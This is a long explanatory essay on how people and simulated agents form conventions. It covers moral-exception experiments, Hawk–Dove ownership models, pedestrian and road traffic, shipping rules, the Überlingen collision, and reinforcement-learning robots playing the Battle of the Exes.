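People were more willing to let Hank break the rule when the stranger offered more money, and less willing when the damage called for more compensation. This fits the idea that people imagine a bargain with the neighbour, since a larger offer leaves more money to compensate him or her. But 59.7% of participants rejected every request they saw. The number of participants left after these people were excluded suggests that the figure covers only the cash offers. When the son's life was at risk, the vast majority accepted breaking the rule.

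The same pattern could arise if people compared the total benefit with the total harm, so Levine and colleagues ran a second study. The stranger offered Hank $1 million to paint the house of Steve, whom Hank had never met and could not contact. Hank had also read about Carol, whose house someone had painted by accident. Participants chose which action was most morally acceptable, and 163 of them passed the comprehension checks.

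| Most acceptable action | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and give some money to Steve only | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and give some money to both Steve and Carol | about 10% |
| Accept and keep all the money | 3.7% |
| Accept and donate the money to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept and give some money to Carol only | 0% |

Someone who only wanted the money to do the most good would probably choose charity, and someone who cared equally about two strangers with repainted houses would have no reason to favour Steve. Favouring Steve makes sense if Hank needs Steve's hypothetical consent but not Carol's.

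In the final two studies, the offer stayed at $1 million and only the description of the neighbour changed. Hank knew either that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree, or that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse even a deal that left him better off. The first study was inconclusive, but a larger repeat with 582 participants found that people were clearly more likely to favour accepting the money and sharing it when the neighbour was reasonable. People therefore considered whether this particular owner would consent, as well as the size of the sum.

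The stakes here are the stranger's offer, which Hank gives up if he keeps the rule, and the damage done if he breaks it. Larger offers made exceptions more acceptable, and greater damage made them less acceptable. Neither stake is the loss from failing to coordinate. The neighbour also has no choice to make in the story, so Hank and the neighbour cannot end up with mismatched choices, as two drivers can.

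These were moral judgments about deliberately strange stories, and nobody had to risk their own money or face an angry neighbour. Levine and colleagues also recognise that if people checked every case to see whether the rule gave the right answer, the rule would no longer save time or make behaviour predictable. People may also persuade themselves that the other party would agree to whatever suits them.

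### Ownership without an alternative

In Hank's dilemma, the house belongs to his neighbour, but some theorists regard ownership itself as a convention. Game theorists often model it with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two parties want the same resource and each can either fight for it or back down. If they both fight, they risk injury. They can avoid this by letting whoever already has the resource keep it, or by always letting the newcomer take it, as when a host gives up the best chair to a guest.

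Smead and Forber (2022), in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, consider models in which the connections between individuals change over time. These models tend to produce norms against ownership, in which the possessor gives way. This is puzzling if ownership is a convention, because real ownership is so common. They suggest that the value of the resource may matter. Ownership is conventional but rarely evolves when the value is low, and becomes predominant but less conventional when it is high.

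A simpler contest, without a changing network, shows how this could happen. Suppose the possessor wins 60% of fights, perhaps because it knows the ground, and the loser suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by 10. Backing down gives a payoff of 0. If the resource is worth *V*, fighting an opponent who also fights gives the possessor an average payoff of 0.6 × *V* − 0.4 × 10, and the intruder 0.4 × *V* − 0.6 × 10. Each backs down from an opponent who is sure to fight only if its own average payoff from fighting is less than 0.

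| Value of the resource | Possessor's average payoff from fighting | Intruder's average payoff from fighting | Peaceful arrangements that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −4 | Possessor keeps it, or intruder takes it |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | Possessor keeps it |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | None, because both fight |

When the resource is worth 5, a rule that the possessor keeps it and a rule that the possessor gives it up would each work if people expected it, so ownership meets Lewis's condition that a convention must have an alternative. At 10, the possessor would rather fight than give the resource up, so only ownership can last. People may respect ownership as reliably as before, but it is no longer arbitrary. At 20, ownership breaks down too.

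A measure of predictability such as surprisal would not distinguish ownership at 5 from ownership at 10, since the possessor keeps the resource every time in both cases. A stable pattern therefore does not prove that a convention exists. This matters less in the Battle of the Exes, because the players have identical roles and any arrangement that favours one has a mirror image that favours the other.

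Raising the value of the resource widens the payoff gap between the party who gets it and the party who backs down. It does not change what the pair lose by fighting, because one of them gets the resource either way and the injury is their only joint loss. Making the injury more severe increases that loss but leaves the gap unchanged. If the harm from injury rises to 20 while the resource is worth 10, both parties would again back down from a determined opponent, and both peaceful arrangements can last. In this contest, then, ownership becomes less conventional as the payoff gap widens and more conventional as failed coordination does more harm.

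People may favour ownership for other reasons too. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) reports a laboratory experiment based on Hawk–Dove, in which possession led people to coordinate only on letting the possessor keep the asset. They coordinated best when the possessor had earned it, which suggests that ideas about merit can make one arrangement more attractive than another.

Smead and Forber argue that a conventional ownership norm can originate in a non-conventional way. In the simple contest, this could happen if the value of the resource fell from 10 to 5, making the alternative workable when everyone already expected possessors to keep what they have.

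### Creating a rule, keeping to it and making an exception

None of this shows that people become less likely to form or keep a convention when failing to coordinate has worse consequences. The canteen players never established a safe rule, while Hank considered an exception to a rule he already had. In the ownership model, the value of the resource determines whether people have more than one workable rule to choose from.

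High stakes can nevertheless favour either a rule or an exception, and a comparison like the earlier one shows why. Suppose that in a particular case, following the rule fails with probability *r* and making an exception fails with probability *x*. Failure costs *L* either way, and working out the exception takes effort worth *D*. The exception is worthwhile if

(*r* − *x*) × *L* > *D*

A larger *L* therefore strengthens the case for whichever option is less likely to fail. On a clear road, keeping right is much safer than improvising, so *r* is smaller than *x*, and the worse a crash would be, the more reason a driver has to keep right. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, keeping right is certain to fail, and the danger of a serious crash is a reason to stop or, if the way is clear, to cross the centre line.

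The value of *x* also depends on whether the other party can foresee the exception. An oncoming driver who can see the tree may slow down, expecting someone to cross the line. One who cannot see it will probably keep driving, relying on the rule that the first driver has decided to break. Imagining what the two drivers would agree to is then little help, because only one of them knows about the tree.

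## Do roads, pavements, shipping and aviation fit the claim?

Hawkins and Goldstone introduced their idea with drivers and pedestrians but tested it on people steering triangles around a screen. Other researchers have filmed real walkers and drivers, and accident investigators have reconstructed what happened when pilots failed to coordinate. If how much harm failed coordination does determines whether people rely on a convention, drivers, ships' officers and pilots should follow firm conventions and pedestrians should have none. The first three groups do follow firm rules, but pedestrians also have a convention, though a loose one.

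### Which side do pedestrians pass on?

In a 2009 experiment, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had pairs of people walk towards each other along a narrow corridor and avoid colliding. They passed on the right 81% of the time. People showed no such preference when walking around a stationary obstacle, so they don't step to the right just because it is physically easier. *Virtual Sensing and Virtual Reality*, a review of new methods for studying crowds, adds that people in most Western countries prefer the right.

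This comes close to a convention in Lewis's sense. Passing on the left would work equally well if everyone did it, and a walker who expects others to keep right has a reason to do the same. (The experiment measured where people walked and not what they expected, so that last part is an inference.)

The preference is much weaker than the rule of the road, though. A choice that goes one way 81% of the time has an average surprisal of 0.70 bits, compared with 1 for a coin toss and 0 for drivers who always keep right. The 81% figure may even overstate the convention's influence. Suppose each walker independently starts towards their own right two times in three. Both go right in 4/9 of encounters, both go left in 1/9, and they block each other in the other 4/9. If blocked pairs keep trying until they match, 80% of all pairs end up passing on the right. A figure like 81% could therefore come from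 people who lean only modestly to the right and settle nearly half of their encounters by watching each other.

When researchers repeated the corridor experiment in virtual reality, with two people controlling the avatars, 95% passed on the right. Colliding avatars hurt nobody, so the preference should have been weaker if only the consequences of failure mattered. Perhaps an avatar shows less about where its owner is about to step, which would make improvising harder.

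Walkers who improvise tend to swerve early in the manoeuvre. *Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach* (2026) analysed 30 encounters between two oncoming pedestrians and found that they typically swerved before they drew level. Walkers do not always contribute equally to avoiding a collision. *Ecological Data Reveal Imbalances in Collision Avoidance Due to Groups' Social Interaction* (2024) studied pairs of companions meeting lone walkers head-on and traced the imbalance to how the companions were interacting.

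Improvising fails when both people correct at the same time. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (2024) simulates the dance in which two walkers step to the same side, notice, and both step back again. Few of the simulated encounters ended in a collision, but most of those that did, 25 in all, included this dance. A real pedestrian can also just stop, which is one reason the dance is less dangerous on a pavement than it would be on a motorway.

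Crowds can look more rule-governed than they are. *Traffic Instabilities in Self-Organized Pedestrian Crowds* (Moussaïd, Guillot and colleagues, 2012) describes how two opposing streams of people separate into lanes with no outside control. An observer could predict where the next walker will go, even though each walker may only be avoiding the people in front. These lanes depend on people heading in similar directions. In *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds*, volunteers crossed an 8-by-6-metre area between assigned gates, and the order disappeared once their directions varied by about 16 degrees.

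Failed coordination can be as deadly in a crowd of pedestrians as on the road. *Robust spatial self-organization in crowds of asynchronous pedestrians* notes that turbulence in a crowd can make people's movements uncontrollable and lead to serious disasters. But people in a crush have no room to follow a rule and little chance to agree on one.

### The day Sweden changed sides

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left. MoneyWeek's *3 September 1967* notes that Norwegians and Finns drove on the right, and that virtually every car in Sweden had its steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. The Swedish convention was therefore worse than driving on the right, but no driver could safely switch alone.

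The government arranged for everyone to switch together. It sent out a pamphlet that, according to 99% Invisible, explained a new hexagonal road sign marked H (for *höger*, right) and, most importantly, gave the date. Popular Science reports that a taxi driver stopped at 4:50 on the morning of 3 September, crossed to the right-hand side, stopped again, and drove on ten minutes later with everyone else. The campaign was a public announcement that each Swede could expect the others to have heard, which the canteen players lacked.

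Drivers kept their old habits after the changeover. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, summarises work which concluded that training drivers beforehand might do more harm than good. Drivers who were in unfamiliar surroundings at the changeover made fewer errors than those who stayed put, but made more when they returned home. This suggests that people followed the old convention partly out of habit, prompted by familiar streets, and did not work out the consequences of a crash each time.

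On the first Monday after Sweden switched sides of the road, there were 125 accidents, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, according to The Daily Omnivore's *Dagen H* (2011). The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* reports that motor insurance claims fell by 40% at first, as people drove more cautiously, but returned to their old level in about six weeks. The exact percentage is hard to trace to an original source. Accident rates took up to two years to return to normal. Temporary speed limits, 10 km/h lower than before, explain part of the improvement.

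So drivers had fewer accidents when they could least trust the convention and their own reflexes, because they slowed down and paid attention. They soon stopped being so careful. A well-established convention lets people drive fast while thinking about something else, which is the saving in effort that the earlier comparison allowed for.

The Swedish switch is weak evidence on whether high stakes create conventions, because a head-on crash was just as deadly on either side of the road. It is better evidence that replacing a convention is expensive. The Adam Smith Institute counts over 1,000 new buses and 8,000 converted ones, in addition to the trams that cities had to withdraw.

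### Streets without signs

If conventions exist to prevent dangerous failures, removing them from a street should cause accidents. Some towns have tried this with "shared space" schemes, which remove signals, signs, kerbs and lane markings and leave drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to negotiate. *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles* (2017) reports that in video recordings of one such street in Hamburg, drivers and pedestrians often gave way to each other out of courtesy instead of strictly following the traffic rules.

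The best-known example is the Laweiplein, a junction in the Dutch town of Drachten that about 22,000 vehicles use a day. In *Shared Space*, the architect Ben Hamilton-Baillie reports that after engineers rebuilt it without traffic lights, injuries fell from an average of 8.3 a year to 1, and delays fell too. He advocates these schemes, but the figures come from the local authority.

However, the engineers also replaced the lights with a roundabout. SWOV studied 201 Dutch roundabouts and found that converting an ordinary intersection to a roundabout reduced casualties by 71%. That alone would bring 8.3 injuries a year down to about 2.4, or about 7 over the three years of the Drachten figures. The actual number was 3, but with numbers this small, chance could explain the difference. A roundabout also has its own convention, since everyone goes round it in the same direction.

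Other schemes did not use a roundabout. In Norrköping, Sweden, planners turned a signal-controlled junction into an open square, which about 13,000 vehicles cross each day. Hamilton-Baillie reports lower speeds and shorter delays, though older and partially sighted people remained uneasy. At a five-way junction in Oosterwolde, in the Netherlands, speeds and serious accidents fell after planners removed the priority markings.

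In *Before-after safety analysis of a shared space implementation*, Orsini, Batista and colleagues (2023) made a more careful comparison in Dolo, a small Italian town. They filmed a street beside a kindergarten on one day in 2017 and one in 2020, after it was redesigned as a shared space. From the near misses, they estimated that the risk of a crash had fallen by 53%. But the estimate depends on only eight near misses before and five after. Traffic had also fallen by about a fifth, perhaps partly because of the pandemic, and they had no unchanged street for comparison. Inside the shared space, drivers gave way to pedestrians and cyclists no more often than before. Speeds fell at most points, which probably improved safety more than any new negotiation between road users did. Orsini and colleagues also describe the redesign of Exhibition Road in London, after which Kaparias, Bell and colleagues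 (2013) recorded fewer conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians.

These streets fit the claim in one way, because people can manage without formal rules where drivers go slowly enough that a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. Pedestrians seem to agree. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) cites British research in which people felt anxious near fast vehicles and still looked for proper crossings, sometimes even when this meant a longer walk.

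High stakes may lead people to adopt a convention, but people can also raise the stakes once they trust one. Hawkins and Goldstone treat the stakes as a fixed condition that people respond to, and in their experiment they were fixed. Drivers, however, choose their speed. They go faster when lanes and signals make them confident that nobody will step into the road, and without that confidence they slow down, which makes a collision less harmful.

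### How do two ships avoid each other?

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (NOAA edition) contain a rule much like keeping right. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, or nearly so, each turns to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side. An officer who is unsure whether a meeting is head-on must assume that it is. This makes it less likely that one crew will think the rule applies while the other does not.

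Another rule prevents something like the sidewalk salsa. Officers should make any change of course large enough for the other vessel's crew to notice, by eye or on radar, and avoid a series of small changes. A ship may turn too slowly to correct a misunderstanding as a pedestrian can, with one more step, so its first change of course has to make the officers' intention plain.

The regulations also leave room for improvising. If one of two ships must keep clear, the other must hold its course and speed so that the first can predict where it will be. But if the first does nothing, the second may act. Once the ships are so close that the first can no longer prevent a collision alone, the second must act. A more general rule lets ships depart from the regulations when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

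On US inland waters, crews can also agree on a different way of passing. On some rivers, the ship travelling downstream has the right of way and proposes how to pass, presumably because a ship moving with the current is harder to stop. So even when the stakes are high, mariners use both convention and spontaneous coordination. They start with the convention and adjust to each other when it fails or when they can talk.

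### Two rules over Lake Constance

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart. In case that fails, each aircraft carries a device called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which first warns the pilots of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, the devices on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

When two aircraft are at risk of colliding, the convention is for each crew to obey its collision-avoidance device. The devices determine which aircraft will climb, so nobody has to decide that in advance. Obeying is safe as long as the other crew obeys too.

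On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations with a faulty telephone system, noticed the conflict too late. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes the sequence of events.

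| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb". The crew are starting to descend | TCAS: "descend". The pilot obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear |
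| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

A co-pilot on the Tupolev, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that the device's instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The Boeing and the Tupolev would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS or both had obeyed the controller. Under TCAS, one plane would have climbed while the other descended. Under the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and neither knew what the other was doing.

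The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but elsewhere it described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU found the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory too. In January 2001, as the aviation writer James Albright recounts, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had already received conflicting instructions in the same way. Those pilots saw each other, and the aircraft missed by 35 feet. Over Überlingen, the aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres per second in the dark, and the BFU concluded that neither crew could have avoided the other by sight.

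US regulations already gave TCAS priority, according to Albright. The BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to require the same everywhere, and MiGFlug's *Überlingen* dates the change to November 2003. People in aviation had known for decades how deadly a mid-air collision would be, which helped lead them to develop two good safety systems. But there was no clear international rule about which system took priority until after one had contradicted the other and people had died.

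### What else could explain the pattern?

Greetings don't fit the claim easily. Someone who holds out a hand to a person leaning in for a kiss is embarrassed only for a moment, yet people in many places know quite precisely whether to shake hands, bow or kiss, and how many times. The custom can be worthwhile even when each failure does little harm, because it saves people from working out how to greet each other several times a day. A greeting also expresses respect, so getting it wrong on purpose can do more harm than getting it wrong by accident.

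In the traffic examples, the harm from failure varies together with other conditions that make improvising difficult.

| Setting | Harm from failure | Chance to adjust in time | Main way of coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Embarrassment | Good | Local custom |
| Pavement | Usually a bump | Good | Watching each other, with a lean to one side |
| Shared street | Injury | Fair, at low speed | Watching each other, and courtesy |
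| Ordinary road | Death | Poor at high speed | A fixed side, backed by law |
| Open sea | Loss of ships and lives | Poor, because ships turn and stop slowly | Fixed rules, with exceptions |
| Airliners | Death of everyone aboard | Very poor by sight | Controllers, then TCAS |

Speed is the hardest of these conditions to separate from the stakes. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 km/h stops in about 8 metres, while one travelling at 100 km/h needs about 83. Two cars approaching head-on, each at 100 km/h, would therefore have to start reacting about 166 metres apart to stop in time. Higher speed makes improvising more likely to fail and makes each failure worse, so either effect could explain why drivers need a rule. Ships are slow compared with cars, but improvising is still hard for them because they take a long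 time to turn or stop.

Visibility matters for a similar reason. People cannot adjust to someone they cannot see, so a driver approaching the brow of a hill has to rely on the oncoming driver keeping right. Poor visibility can favour a convention even when the stakes stay the same, as it seemed to among Hawkins and Goldstone's pairs with payoffs of 2 and 1.

The number of strangers people meet explains less, because city pedestrians, like drivers, mostly meet strangers. Hamilton-Baillie found no evidence at the Laweiplein that drivers from elsewhere coped any worse than locals. Perhaps visitors already have the habit of slowing down and giving way.

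Legal enforcement might be the whole reason why drivers keep to one side much more consistently than pedestrians, since police enforce this on roads but nobody enforces it on pavements. The Swedish government also changed the driving convention by changing the law. But legislators regulate roads partly because crashes kill people, so the law may be one of the ways in which high stakes lead to conventions. Experiments with the Battle of the Exes leave legislators out, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a government will step in.

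We can't separate these influences by watching traffic, because nobody can make head-on crashes harmless while keeping speed and visibility the same. Even if someone could, drivers might keep right because everyone else did. An epidemic comes closer to the comparison we need, because it makes passing close to a stranger more dangerous without making anyone walk faster or see less. If researchers had filmed the same corridor before and during an outbreak, with no arrows on the floor either time, and pedestrians had kept right more consistently during the outbreak, that would be fairly good evidence that the severity of failure matters in its own right.

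## Can reflexes combined with learning reproduce the human pattern?

In a simulation, researchers can change the payoffs without changing anyone's speed or eyesight, which they can't do on a real road. Freire and colleagues did this with pairs of simulated robots that play the Battle of the Exes. Each robot has reflexes for adjusting to its partner within a round and a learning program that picks up patterns from one round to the next. Because both ways of coordinating are built in, the researchers can count how often the robots use each or switch one of them off. They call the design control-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards.

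### Two layers and the link between them

Each robot is a disc with two wheels and three pairs of left and right sensors. One pair detects the better place, one the worse place and one the other robot. A sensor responds more strongly the closer its target is.

In the lower, "reactive" layer, the sensor readings set the wheel speeds directly. To steer towards a place, the robot uses the rule

left wheel speed = 0.3 + right sensor − left sensor

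right wheel speed = 0.3 + left sensor − right sensor

If the place is to the right, the right sensor might read 0.2 and the left 0.1. The left wheel then turns at 0.4 and the right wheel at 0.2, so the robot curves right, towards the place. Reversing the signs makes the robot curve away from the other robot. This combination of attraction and reactive avoidance involves no learning or memory.

The upper, "adaptive" layer does the learning. It stores only whether the last round's outcome for its own robot was "high" (the better payoff), "low" (the worse one) or "tie". At the start of the next round, it chooses one of three actions, "go high", "go low" or "none".

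Inhibition links the layers. "Go high" switches off the robot's attraction to the worse place, and "go low" switches off its attraction to the better one. "None" switches off nothing, so the reflexes control the whole round. An earlier version of the paper, *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions in Multi-Agent Populations* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2018), specifies that avoidance stays on even when the robot has chosen a destination, so a robot that has chosen "go high" may still swerve away from its partner. In the simultaneous condition, the reflexes play no part. The robot goes straight to the place it has chosen, or to a random place if it has chosen "none".

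A one-round memory is enough for turn-taking, since a robot only has to learn to go for the low payoff after a high one and the high payoff after a low one. It is also enough for one robot to get the better place every time. But it can't support each player always going to the same side of the screen, because the upper layer stores the last payoff but not its location.

### How a reward changes the next choice

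After each round, the upper layer compares what happened with what it expected. For each of the three remembered outcomes it keeps a value, *V*, which estimates the rewards that usually follow. The error is

error = reward + 0.40 × *V*(new outcome) − *V*(previous outcome)

A positive error means the round went better than expected. The 0.40 is a discount factor, and it makes the robot rather short-sighted, because a payoff in the next round counts for only 40% of the same payoff now. The robot then makes two adjustments:

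*V*(previous outcome) changes by 0.15 × error

score of the action, after that previous outcome, changes by 0.45 × error

Scores cannot fall below zero. They determine how likely the robot is to choose each action the next time it is in the same situation:

probability of an action = (its score + 1) / (sum of the three scores + 3)

Suppose that every value and score starts at zero, so each action has a probability of 1/3. After a tie, a robot chooses "go high" and gets the better place, which gives a reward of 2. The error is 2 + 0 − 0 = 2, so the score of "go high" after a tie rises to 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, and its probability becomes 1.9/3.9 = 0.49. If the reward is 4 instead, the score rises to 1.8 and the probability to 2.8/4.8 = 0.58, so the robot commits faster when the reward is bigger.

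However, nothing in these rules represents risk. If the first round is a tie, the error is zero and the robot learns nothing. A tie can count against an action only once the robot has come to expect something better. In the example, the win also raised *V*(tie) to 0.3 with a payoff of 2, or to 0.6 with a payoff of 4. If the robot goes high after a later tie and ties again, the error is −0.18 or −0.36, and the probability of "go high" falls from 0.49 to 0.48 or from 0.58 to 0.57. So the stakes affect the robots almost entirely through what they win. A human driver can keep right because a crash would be fatal, but these robots can't take that kind of risk into account.

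### How closely did the robots match people?

Freire and colleagues ran 50 pairs of robots in each of the four conditions of Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment, with the same payoffs and numbers of rounds. Each cell in the table gives the human average first and the robots' average second.

| Condition | Payoffs | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 4, 1 | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.56, 1.09 |
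| Real-time | 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.71, 1.17 |
| Simultaneous | 4, 1 | about 0.70, 0.46 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.62, 1.16 |
| Simultaneous | 2, 1 | about 0.70, 0.45 | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.61, 1.18 |

In real time, the robots wasted about as little money as people did and shared it about as fairly. When they had to choose blind, they did much worse than people. Their efficiency was slightly below 0.50, which is what two players would get by tossing coins to choose between the places, since they would tie half the time. Learning seems to have hurt the robots slightly, probably because both learned to go to the better place, which pays more.

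The robots were also far less predictable than people in every condition. Their surprisal can exceed 1 because a round has three possible outcomes, since one player, the other, or neither can get the better payoff. A pair that tied in 12% of rounds and otherwise tossed a coin for the better payoff would score about 1.4. The robots were slightly more predictable than that, though some of the difference may come from scoring such short games. A few robot pairs settled into turn-taking or one-sided dominance, most often in real time with payoffs of 4 and 1.

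Freire and colleagues put more weight on how the conditions ranked than on the size of the scores. Like people, robots in real time were more stable with payoffs of 4 and 1 than with 2 and 1, and blind robots were about equally stable with both. The simulation also used the same unequal numbers of rounds as the human experiment, but these probably mattered as little as they did for people, since the blind robots' scores differed by only 0.02.

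But the robots reproduced only half of the human result. With payoffs of 2 and 1, people were less stable when they could see each other move, which Hawkins and Goldstone explained by canalization (players who can adjust in time have less need of a rule). The robots scored nearly the same in real time (1.17) as when they chose blind (1.18). The robot paper obscures this contrast by giving the human real-time score for these payoffs as 0.61 instead of 0.71. This looks like a copying error, because 0.61 is the score Hawkins and Goldstone report for the simultaneous pairs. The error makes it appear that seeing each other made no difference to people either.

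The robots also cannot reproduce the long early standoffs that, in Hawkins and Goldstone's account, push people towards a rule when the gap between payoffs is wider. The robots' avoidance reflex has the same strength whatever the payoffs. A larger payoff can send both robots towards the better place more often, but it can't make either one less likely to give way once they meet. If the robots become more stable when the gap is wider, they do so for a different reason, and we can't conclude from the match that people become more stable for that reason too.

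Even the close match in efficiency is weaker evidence than it looks, because Freire and colleagues chose the discount factor and learning rates that best fitted the human data and then compared the model with the same data. A stricter test would keep those values fixed and use the model to predict how people behave with payoffs that nobody has tried yet.

### What does each layer do alone?

Freire and colleagues also ran the robots with one layer switched off.

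| Version | Efficiency (4, 1) | Efficiency (2, 1) | Surprisal (4, 1) | Surprisal (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes only | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Learning only | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

With reflexes alone, the robots tied in about half of all rounds, even with payoffs of 2 and 1. This counts against the idea that people in a crowd can rely on avoidance because the stakes are low. Low stakes might make failing half the time tolerable, but they don't make avoidance work better, and pedestrians don't bump into half the people they meet.

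One reason may be that the robots face a harder problem than pedestrians do. Two people who meet on a pavement usually want to get past each other. The exes are both drawn to the same spot, so the reflex that keeps them apart competes with another that pulls them together. The robots also start in mirror-image positions and follow identical rules, so little makes one of them give way first, and the result resembles the sidewalk salsa.

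(The two reflex-only efficiencies ought to be equal. The sensors respond to how close a place is and not to what it pays, so a robot without a learning layer has no means of telling a 4 from a 2. A difference of 0.05 over thousands of simulated rounds is too large to be likely by chance, so the two simulations may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.)

The learning-only scores match those in the simultaneous condition, where only the learning layer operates. Together, the two layers reduce ties from about half of all rounds to between 12% and 14%. Freire and colleagues conclude that each layer depends on the other. Reflexes prevent ties in the early rounds, which lets the learning layer collect rewards to learn from. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the robot learns nothing from a tie at the start.

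The robots could be fairly efficient without learning any convention. If the upper layer just picked an action at random each round, the robots would often set off for different places, and when both set off for the same one, avoidance might push one of them out of the ring in time. The high surprisal suggests that something like this accounts for much of their success, since a pair that ties in only 12% of rounds and is still hard to predict must be settling most rounds as they happen. Running the full model with its learning rates set to zero would show how much the learning adds. Freire and colleagues do not report that version, but they have published their code.

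### Why does "none" lose ground?

If stakes determine how people coordinate, the robots should rely on their reflexes in fewer rounds as the gap between the payoffs widens. Freire and colleagues tested this with six sets of payoffs, from 1 and 1 up to 32 and 1, and counted how often the robots chose "go high" or "go low" instead of "none". A robot choosing at random would do so two-thirds of the time. As expected, the robots did so steadily more often as the gap widened. The researchers predict that people will also converge on a convention faster, and use more deliberate control to do so, when the gap is wider.

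This must happen because "none" earns less on average than the other two actions. A robot that chooses "none" and gets a reward of 4 raises its probability of choosing it again from 0.33 to 0.58, just as it would for "go high". If all three actions earned the same on average, bigger rewards would make every robot commit faster, but some would commit to "none", and its average share would stay at roughly a third.

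The results for the reflex-only robots suggest why. When both robots choose "none", they tie about half the time. At the start, when all actions are equally likely, both choose "none" in a ninth of rounds, which would produce ties in about 6% of all rounds. The full model ties in only 12% of rounds with payoffs of 4 and 1, so this combination could account for a large part of its failures. The robots would then gradually choose "none" less often, and the decline would be faster with larger rewards. Freire and colleagues don't describe a mechanism or report the average reward for each action, which would show whether this explanation is right.

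A robot that seldom chooses "none" has not necessarily formed a convention, though. Two robots that both choose "go high" every time make full use of the learning layer but still depend on avoidance in every round. Very wide gaps may even encourage this. Suppose a robot wins 32 after a tie, which raises *V*(tie) to 0.15 × 32 = 4.8. If it goes low after its next tie and collects 1, the error is 1 − 4.8 = −3.8, so the rules treat successful coordination as a failure. With payoffs of 4 and 1, the same choice would produce a positive error of 0.4. Turn-taking requires each robot to learn to go low half the time, so a gap of 31 could make it harder to learn. Measuring the surprisal and fairness of pairs at each gap would show whether it did.

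Some human evidence also counts against the prediction, at least for players who choose without seeing each other's choices. In the Tsinghua experiment, pairs with the narrowest gap were the first to start taking turns. But that game also offered a compromise and held the pair's total payoff constant, so it isn't a direct test.

The six sets of payoffs also change the different kinds of "stakes" together. Going from 1 and 1 to 32 and 1 raises the payoff gap from 0 to 31, and the pair's loss from a tie from 2 to 33. The robots are also sensitive to the overall scale of the payoffs. In this model, multiplying both payoffs by a number has the same effect as multiplying the 0.45 learning rate by that number. Unlike real people, the robots therefore learn more slowly when the experimenter enters the same payoff in dollars instead of cents. One win raises the probability of "go high" from 0.333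 to 0.49 if the experimenter enters the better payoff as 2 cents, but only to 0.335 if the experimenter enters it as 0.02 dollars.

Running the model with payoffs of 3 and 2, and of 4 and 2, would help to separate these effects. Running the same test with people would also help, but it would cost much more.

### Robots that mind earning less than their partner

People in Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment settled into patterns within a few dozen rounds, much faster than simple learners usually do. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019), in *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, suggest that people learn to take turns quickly because they dislike earning less than their partner. They call this dislike "loss aversion", but it has nothing to do with the cost of a tie or with the students who lost part of a voucher.

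Their agents have no reflex layer. They use Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Each agent subtracts a penalty from its reward:

perceived reward = reward − *α* × (partner's last two rewards − own last two rewards)

The penalty applies only when the partner is ahead. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla found that this was enough, without a second term to penalise an agent for being ahead.

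Because the penalty compares earnings over the last two rounds, agents who take turns avoid it. With payoffs of 4 and 1, each has earned 5. If one agent always gives way, it has earned 2 and its partner 8. With *α* at 0.5, the penalty is 3, so giving way is worth 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 the agent would get from endless ties. With payoffs of 2 and 1, giving way is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as endless ties. A wider gap therefore gives the losing agent a stronger reason to break up a one-sided arrangement. This effect comes from the payoff gap and would remain if the loss from failed coordination stayed constant.

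Without the penalty, blind agents reliably learned to take turns only with very patient settings and more than 100,000 rounds. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla estimate that humans need around 25. In real time, agents without the penalty learned to put off the decision by switching direction endlessly, so the researchers had to impose a time limit. This at least looks like a standoff, which the robots with an avoidance reflex could hardly have. With *α* at 0.5, the agents did not stall, and fairness rose towards 1 much sooner in both conditions.

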